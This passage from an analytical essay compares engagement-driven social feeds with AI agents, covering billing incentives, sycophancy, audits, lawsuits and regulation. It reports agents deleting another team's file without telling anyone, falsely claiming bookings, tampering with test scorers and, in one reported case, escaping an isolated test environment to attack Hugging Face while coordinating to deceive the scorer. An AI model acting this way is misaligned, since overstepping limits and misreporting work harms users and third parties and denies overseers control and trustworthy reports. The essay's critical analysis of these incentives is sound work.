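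Cheating here includes tampering with the software that scores the task, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. A customer who pays per task would have seen that the space was free and paid.

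A business can't infer its own risk from these rates, because its tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. The margins of error are also wide. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the best and the worst is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

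How companies charge can't explain most of this spread. Google's models alone range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8%, so the difference probably comes from how Google built and trained them. But how customers pay does affect who has a reason to look for cheating. If an agent completes 800 of 1,000 tasks and falsely reports success on another 100, a seller charging $1 per completed task collects $900 instead of $800. Unless the buyer checks the work, only conscience or fear for its reputation would stop the seller from keeping the extra $100. Under a flat subscription, a false report brings in no extra fee, though it may still keep an unsuspecting customer from canceling.

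Checking work with software helps only as long as agents can't manipulate the software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Which payment models remove the pull toward engagement

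A fee per completed task removes the seller's incentive to prolong use, because the seller earns nothing from the user's time and pays for the extra computing when a job runs long. But the fee also gives the seller a reason to count more jobs as complete. It therefore benefits users only if someone other than the seller decides which jobs are complete, and does so late enough for hidden faults to appear.

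Flat subscriptions only shift a company's incentive from increasing hours of use to increasing renewals. This is an improvement when people cancel products that fail them, but less of one when they keep subscribing out of habit or because they can't judge the agent's work.

Advertising restores the incentive to increase use as soon as an extra answer brings in more than it costs to produce. Usage billing also restores it, but unlike with feeds, the company profits from the agent's working time, even when the user is away. A business can resist this by tracking its cost per successful task, but a person who asks an agent to sort out their taxes once a year has little to compare the bill with.

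The payment model does not fully explain why companies pursue engagement. In 2025, OpenAI set its target for more daily users before ChatGPT had ads, when each extra visit from a free user cost the company money. A company may pursue engagement at a loss because it hopes to earn from its users later or wants to show investors that it is growing.

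## What the cases share and where agents differ from feeds

In each of these cases, a company raised a metric while something its users cared about got worse.

| Product | What the company measured | Where the metric steered the product | What rose | What suffered | Who noticed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube until 2012 | Clicks | Ranking | Views | Finding the right video | The head of recommendations | 6 months from memo to new metric |
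| YouTube from 2012 | Watch time | Ranking, company-wide goal | Hours watched | Quality of some videos, time viewers later regretted | Engineers, outside critics | About 4 years to add viewers' ratings, nearly 7 to demote borderline videos |
| Facebook | Comments and reactions | Ranking, launches | Daily users, at first | Civility and accuracy of posts | Publishers, parties, Facebook's staff | 2 years 8 months to stop rewarding the angry reaction |
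| Twitter | Predicted engagement | Ranking | Time on the site | How much people wanted the political posts they saw | Outside researchers | X still ranks this way |
| ChatGPT | Ratings, preferences, return visits | Training (ratings), choice of version, launch | Preference, daily return | Soundness of advice | Staff before launch, users after | 4 days for HH, about 3 more months for its sycophantic predecessor |
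| Meta AI | Hearts on messages | Training | Hearts | Helpfulness | Meta's researchers | Not published |
| Cursor's Composer | Users' reactions to its work | Training | The reward | Hard tasks, willingness to edit | Cursor's own monitoring | Not published |

Each row follows nearly the same sequence. The company starts optimizing for a metric, and some of the easiest ways to raise it turn out not to help users, as Goodhart's law predicts. If the company corrects the problem, it usually adds another measure, such as viewers' ratings or a sycophancy test, and keeps the old metric.

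Staff often saw the problem well before the company acted. A Google privacy engineer who left in 2016 had already proposed the change YouTube made in 2019. Facebook's data scientists had evidence against the angry reaction by 2019, but posts kept earning points for it until September 2020. OpenAI's testers had doubts about HH before the launch. Better detection alone would not have made these companies act much sooner, because the people who noticed the problems could not overrule decisions based on the metric.

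The last column makes the AI companies look quicker than they were. HH was so gushing that ordinary users saw the fault within a day or two, while the previous version's subtler flattery lasted for months. The table also can't be used to estimate how often metrics go wrong, because it includes only cases that somebody leaked, published or complained about. It leaves out metrics like Netflix's engagement figures, which seem to reflect good matching between viewers and shows fairly well.

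### An agent writes its own behavior

*Recommended Selves* (2026), following Narayanan, explains that a feed ranks posts by how similar users reacted to similar posts. At worst, it shows somebody the worst post available. An agent isn't limited to existing posts. For example, the simulated booking assistant made up the false news that the *Hamilton* tickets were booked. Training can produce tactics that no person ever posted, so a bad metric can do more damage in an agent than in a feed.

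A feed's engineers can also adjust the ranking after the model makes its predictions and before the user sees the posts. An agent has a similar gap before it acts only if its maker builds one, such as a pause for the user to approve a purchase.

Unlike a feed, an agent starts from a request. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) points out that an ordinary feed has no variable for what the user consciously wants right now. A skipped video doesn't show whether the user disliked the topic, the creator or the tone. Someone who asks an agent for "a direct flight to Denver on Friday, back by Sunday night" has supplied a standard for judging the result. YouTube had to run surveys to get anything comparable. This is a large advantage for agents, provided their makers compare results with requests and don't just count requests.

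The same openness exposes users, because they tell an assistant about debts and illnesses that a feed's ranking system has to infer from clicks. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot selectively misled users based on information it had about them.

### Sellers who write for agents

Publishers on Facebook changed what they wrote once comments brought them a larger audience. A coding agent that works on its user's own files has no equivalent of those publishers, so its maker, unlike Facebook, can test a new version on a small group and learn most of what it will do when everyone uses it.

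The advantage shrinks when an agent shops for a user, because sellers can write listings that agents are more likely to choose. Suppose 10,000 people a month search for a product that one seller offers. Rewriting the listing to influence agents costs the seller $500 a month and brings in sales from an extra 2% of the searches that agents handle, at a profit of $10 per sale.

| Share of searches handled by agents | Extra profit per month | Worth $500? |
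|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | No |
| 25% | $500 | Breaks even |
| 50% | $1,000 | Yes |

A company that tested its shopping agent while few people used such agents would see mostly honest listings. Manipulated listings would appear after the agent had launched successfully, and would increase as it became more popular. Facebook's experience therefore applies almost unchanged to agents that choose among other people's offers.

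### Results that someone can check

The difference that most favors agents is that their work can be checked against a record. A plane ticket shows whether the agent booked the right date, but no record can settle whether a video was the right thing for someone to watch at eleven at night. This gives a company a measure that doesn't depend on the user's mood or habits. It can also shorten arguments inside the company, since everyone agrees that a ticket for the wrong day is a mistake, while Facebook's managers could debate for a year whether anger was harmful.

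Software can check only part of most requests. Suppose a traveler wants a quiet hotel near a conference for under $200 a night. Software can verify the price and distance when the agent books, but the traveler learns about the noise on the first night. One version of the agent always meets the price and distance limits and finds a quiet room half the time. Another meets the limits 90% of the time and, independently, finds a quiet room 90% of the time. They score 100% and 90% on the automatic check, so the company keeps the first. But the first version gives travelers everything they asked for in only 50% of cases, while the second does so in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

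This drift occurs without an engagement metric, and it resembles YouTube's problem with clicks more than it resembles addiction. Surveying travelers a week after the trip would reveal it, but the test would take longer.

### Acting in the user's name

A feed shows content, and it usually harms other people only through what the user then decides to do. An agent sends emails, spends money and deletes files itself. Its mistakes do more to its user than waste a few minutes, and some of the harm falls on people who never chose the product.

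An agent could reserve tables at five restaurants so that its user can decide at the last minute, then cancel four. If 1,000 users do this on the same evening, restaurants lose 4,000 reservations at short notice. Yet every user gets a table, gives the agent five stars and uses it again, so task completion, ratings and return visits all improve. No metric taken from the users would show the harm to restaurants, even one that measured the users' welfare perfectly.

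In August 2026 a New Mexico judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to young users to pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The comparison fits the restaurant bookings even better, because all the harm there falls on outsiders. Feeds may also harm people who don't use them, by changing what publishers and political parties produce, but that harm is spread over a whole society and is hard to measure. A restaurant with four empty tables can identify its loss and complain, so agent makers should hear about the problem sooner if they give outsiders a way to report it.

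### The cost of leaving

People stay on a feed partly because everyone else is there. An agent is hard to leave because it stores its users' preferences, has access to their email, calendar and bank card, and has become part of their routines. Users who switch to another agent don't lose touch with their friends, but they have to set all of this up again.

Suppose switching to a rival agent takes six hours, which a user values at $30 each, and the user expects to need an agent for another year. Switching costs $180, or $15 for each remaining month. The rival must be worth over $15 a month more before switching pays, so the current agent can get worse by nearly that much without losing the user. Someone who signed up yesterday has almost nothing to move and will leave for anything better.

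Return visits by new users should therefore be a better sign of an agent's quality than return visits by loyal ones. Retention across a company's whole user base could rise simply because more users have accumulated history. OpenAI found that the longer people have had ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the more kinds of task they use it for. That finding fits this explanation as well as it fits the company's own.

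Users may stay with an agent because it is hard to move their stored memory and cancel its connections, so retention doesn't prove that the agent is useful. Retention would be better evidence if the company made both easy, because the users who stayed could easily have left.

### When the buyer is not the user

Advertisers pay for feeds, so their buyers and users have always been different people. Many agents have a similar split, in which an employer buys the product, staff work with it and customers sometimes have to deal with it. What the metrics mean depends on both this split and how the seller charges.

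If a manager tells forty support workers to run every ticket through an agent, daily use and retention will both be close to 100%, whatever the workers think of the agent. Usage then reflects the manager's instructions, whereas return visits to a feed at least reflect a user's choice to open the app.

Unlike advertisers, employers see the finished work, can count errors and hours, and can try two suppliers side by side before signing a contract. That should protect the employer from a bad agent, but it protects staff only if the employer cares whether their jobs get worse, and customers only if they can take their business elsewhere.

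### Systrom, Belli and Ambrose on the comparison

Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom said at a StartupGrind event in spring 2025 that AI companies were trying to "juice engagement", as earlier consumer companies had. TechCrunch reported that he objected to chatbots that end each answer with another question to get one more message from the user. He wanted the companies to focus on the quality of their answers.

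Systrom knows how a feed company pursues growth, but he named no company and gave no figures. Some questions are also useful, since an agent that checks which Friday its user means may save them a wasted ticket. Cursor and CharacterFlywheel both report that rewards can distort how often a model asks questions. Systrom's complaint is about questions that come after the user already has the answer they wanted, and the evidence supports him more there. Companion apps that offered "one more thing" got extra messages from people who were trying to leave, and OpenAI later had to reduce teasers in ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that an engagement metric caused either practice.

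Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, draws three lessons from social media in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), about outside audits, privacy and incentives. Twitter and its competitors once voluntarily gave researchers access to data, then withdrew much of it. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data for studying systemic risks.

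Belli argues that chatbot companies, like the platforms before them, run their own safety tests and ask for trust. Even the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on AI safety disclosures, mostly let a company choose its own methods and publish the results without outside confirmation. Belli contrasts this with European food law, which defines what "safe" means and has public authorities take samples.

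Chatbots are also harder to inspect than feeds. Anyone can collect public posts and see what a feed recommends to a test account, but only the user and the company see a private chat. An auditor has to ask users to donate their conversations, and those who agree may not be typical. Agents are easier to inspect than Belli suggests, because their actions leave traces elsewhere. An auditor could hire a few hundred people to give an agent set tasks, then compare its reports with the airline's or shop's records. This would reveal false claims of success, but not which metric the company used to choose the model.

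Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, is more skeptical of the comparison. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls social media and chatbot platforms "vastly different" and warns legislators against reusing social media rules that failed. The list of things to avoid includes age checks for all users, bans for minors, warning labels, time limits and talk of "addiction". Ambrose prefers parental controls, a device setting that marks the user as a child, disclosure of paid content and safeguards for conversations about suicide.

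Ambrose comes close to rejecting the analogy but mainly argues about remedies for children. One can believe both that OpenAI and Facebook faced the same pressure to increase return visits and that a two-hour limit is the wrong response. The objection to time limits is especially strong for agents. An agent may work for six hours while its user sleeps, and limiting the user's screen time would not stop an agent from hiding its mistakes.

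Ambrose also tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". Small models picked up most of their sycophancy before preference training, so a law based on the assumption that engagement metrics are the only cause would probably not work as intended. But OpenAI withdrew a model because of sycophancy after choosing it partly on user approval, so the problem that worries legislators is real.

### Which outside limits reach the metrics

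Lawmakers and courts have moved faster on chatbots than they did on feeds. YouTube adopted watch time in March 2012, and the Los Angeles jury held it liable for its design fourteen years later. California enacted SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But the faster response is not good evidence of what these limits cover.

| Limit | Whom it covers | What it does | Does it reach the metrics? |
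|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, March 2026 | One plaintiff | Awards damages for negligent design | No |
| New Mexico order, August 2026 | Minors in one state | Caps hours, restricts chatbots, requires warnings | Only by capping time |
| Meta's settlement with the states, August 2026 | Users under 18 | Caps hours, mutes notifications, hides likes | Caps time, and gives an auditor access to internal data |
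| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users of companion chatbots, especially minors | Requires disclosure, breaks and a plan for suicidal users | No |
| EU preliminary finding on TikTok, February 2026 | All users | Challenges scrolling, autoplay, notifications and ranking | Partly |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Users of Claude | Discourages the model from seeking engagement | Not the company's choice of metrics |

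#### Verdicts and appeals

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to set aside the Los Angeles verdict. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

In the United States, Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. That protection fits an agent less well, because the agent writes its own messages and takes its own actions. Agent makers may have a weaker defense than YouTube.

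A second Los Angeles trial would have tested similar claims, but Meta and Snap settled before a verdict. The plaintiffs blamed features such as endless scrolling for keeping them hooked (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled on October 30 (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled with two plaintiffs on November 2, during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

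In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March, and the judge added $567 million in August. The judge also capped use by minors at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* that the safety measures are to run for five years. But Huamani and Schuettler note that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and plans to appeal.

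#### Meta's settlement

On August 26, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge has approved the deal for 29 of the states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Teenagers will get a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls this a "hard cap", but *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a default that a parent can lift.

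None of the published terms specifies what Meta should measure. A cap on use can change a metric's effects even when the metric stays the same. Suppose 700 of 1,000 teenagers use the apps for 40 minutes a day and 300 use them for 200 minutes. The average is 88 minutes, and a cap of 120 minutes lowers it to 64. The cap protects the heaviest users, who are most at risk, but a team that wants to raise the average again now has reason to focus on getting the other 700 to stay longer.

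Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalized, which is the part of the settlement that most directly affects ranking. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, a Stanford researcher pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) that infinite scroll stays. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, and could presumably see which metrics its teams use. But most of the auditor's recommendations will not bind Meta, and a researcher at the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents and outside researchers would therefore learn little from them.

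Under one clause, if TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour and lasts ten years instead of five, and Meta pays the states more. A company that restrains itself alone may lose users to rivals that don't. OpenAI described this pressure in its "Code Orange". A shared limit eases that pressure, and would do the same for agents.

The settlement may be hard to copy into law. Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026) reports that some critics think several terms would be unconstitutional if a legislature or court imposed them. Techdirt's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objects that the settlement adds age checks to services that adults also use.

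#### Chatbot laws

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if users could mistake it for a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. New York has a similar law that requires reminders for users of any age.

An early draft of SB 243 went further than the final law by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging users to engage more. Legislators removed that passage, the part that dealt most directly with engagement. The law also exempts bots used only for customer service, a business's operations or certain kinds of productivity work, so it doesn't cover many task agents.

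Other proposals mostly concern children. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. The federal CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. It would not help an adult whose agent falsely reports a booking.

#### TikTok and the European Commission

European regulators have come closer to regulating the metrics. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer all users, including adults, a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender system, and suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service.

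The Commission also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. A product team would normally count frequent opening as a success, but the Commission treated it as a possible warning that the company had a duty to examine. The finding is preliminary, but a regulator could take the same approach to an AI assistant by asking what the company did to find out whether its most frequent users were well served or stuck.

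#### Anthropic's rule on engagement

In its constitution for the AI model Claude, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or actively optimize for engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend does them good. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a working program may not want to learn to write one.

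This is close to the reflective side in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and it covers adults and ordinary tasks, which most chatbot laws leave out. But the rule governs what Claude does in a conversation, not how Anthropic should choose between two finished versions of Claude. At OpenAI, return visits helped HH win at that stage. Outsiders also have no way to enforce the rule, so users depend on Anthropic to notice a breach and act on it even when the metrics look good.
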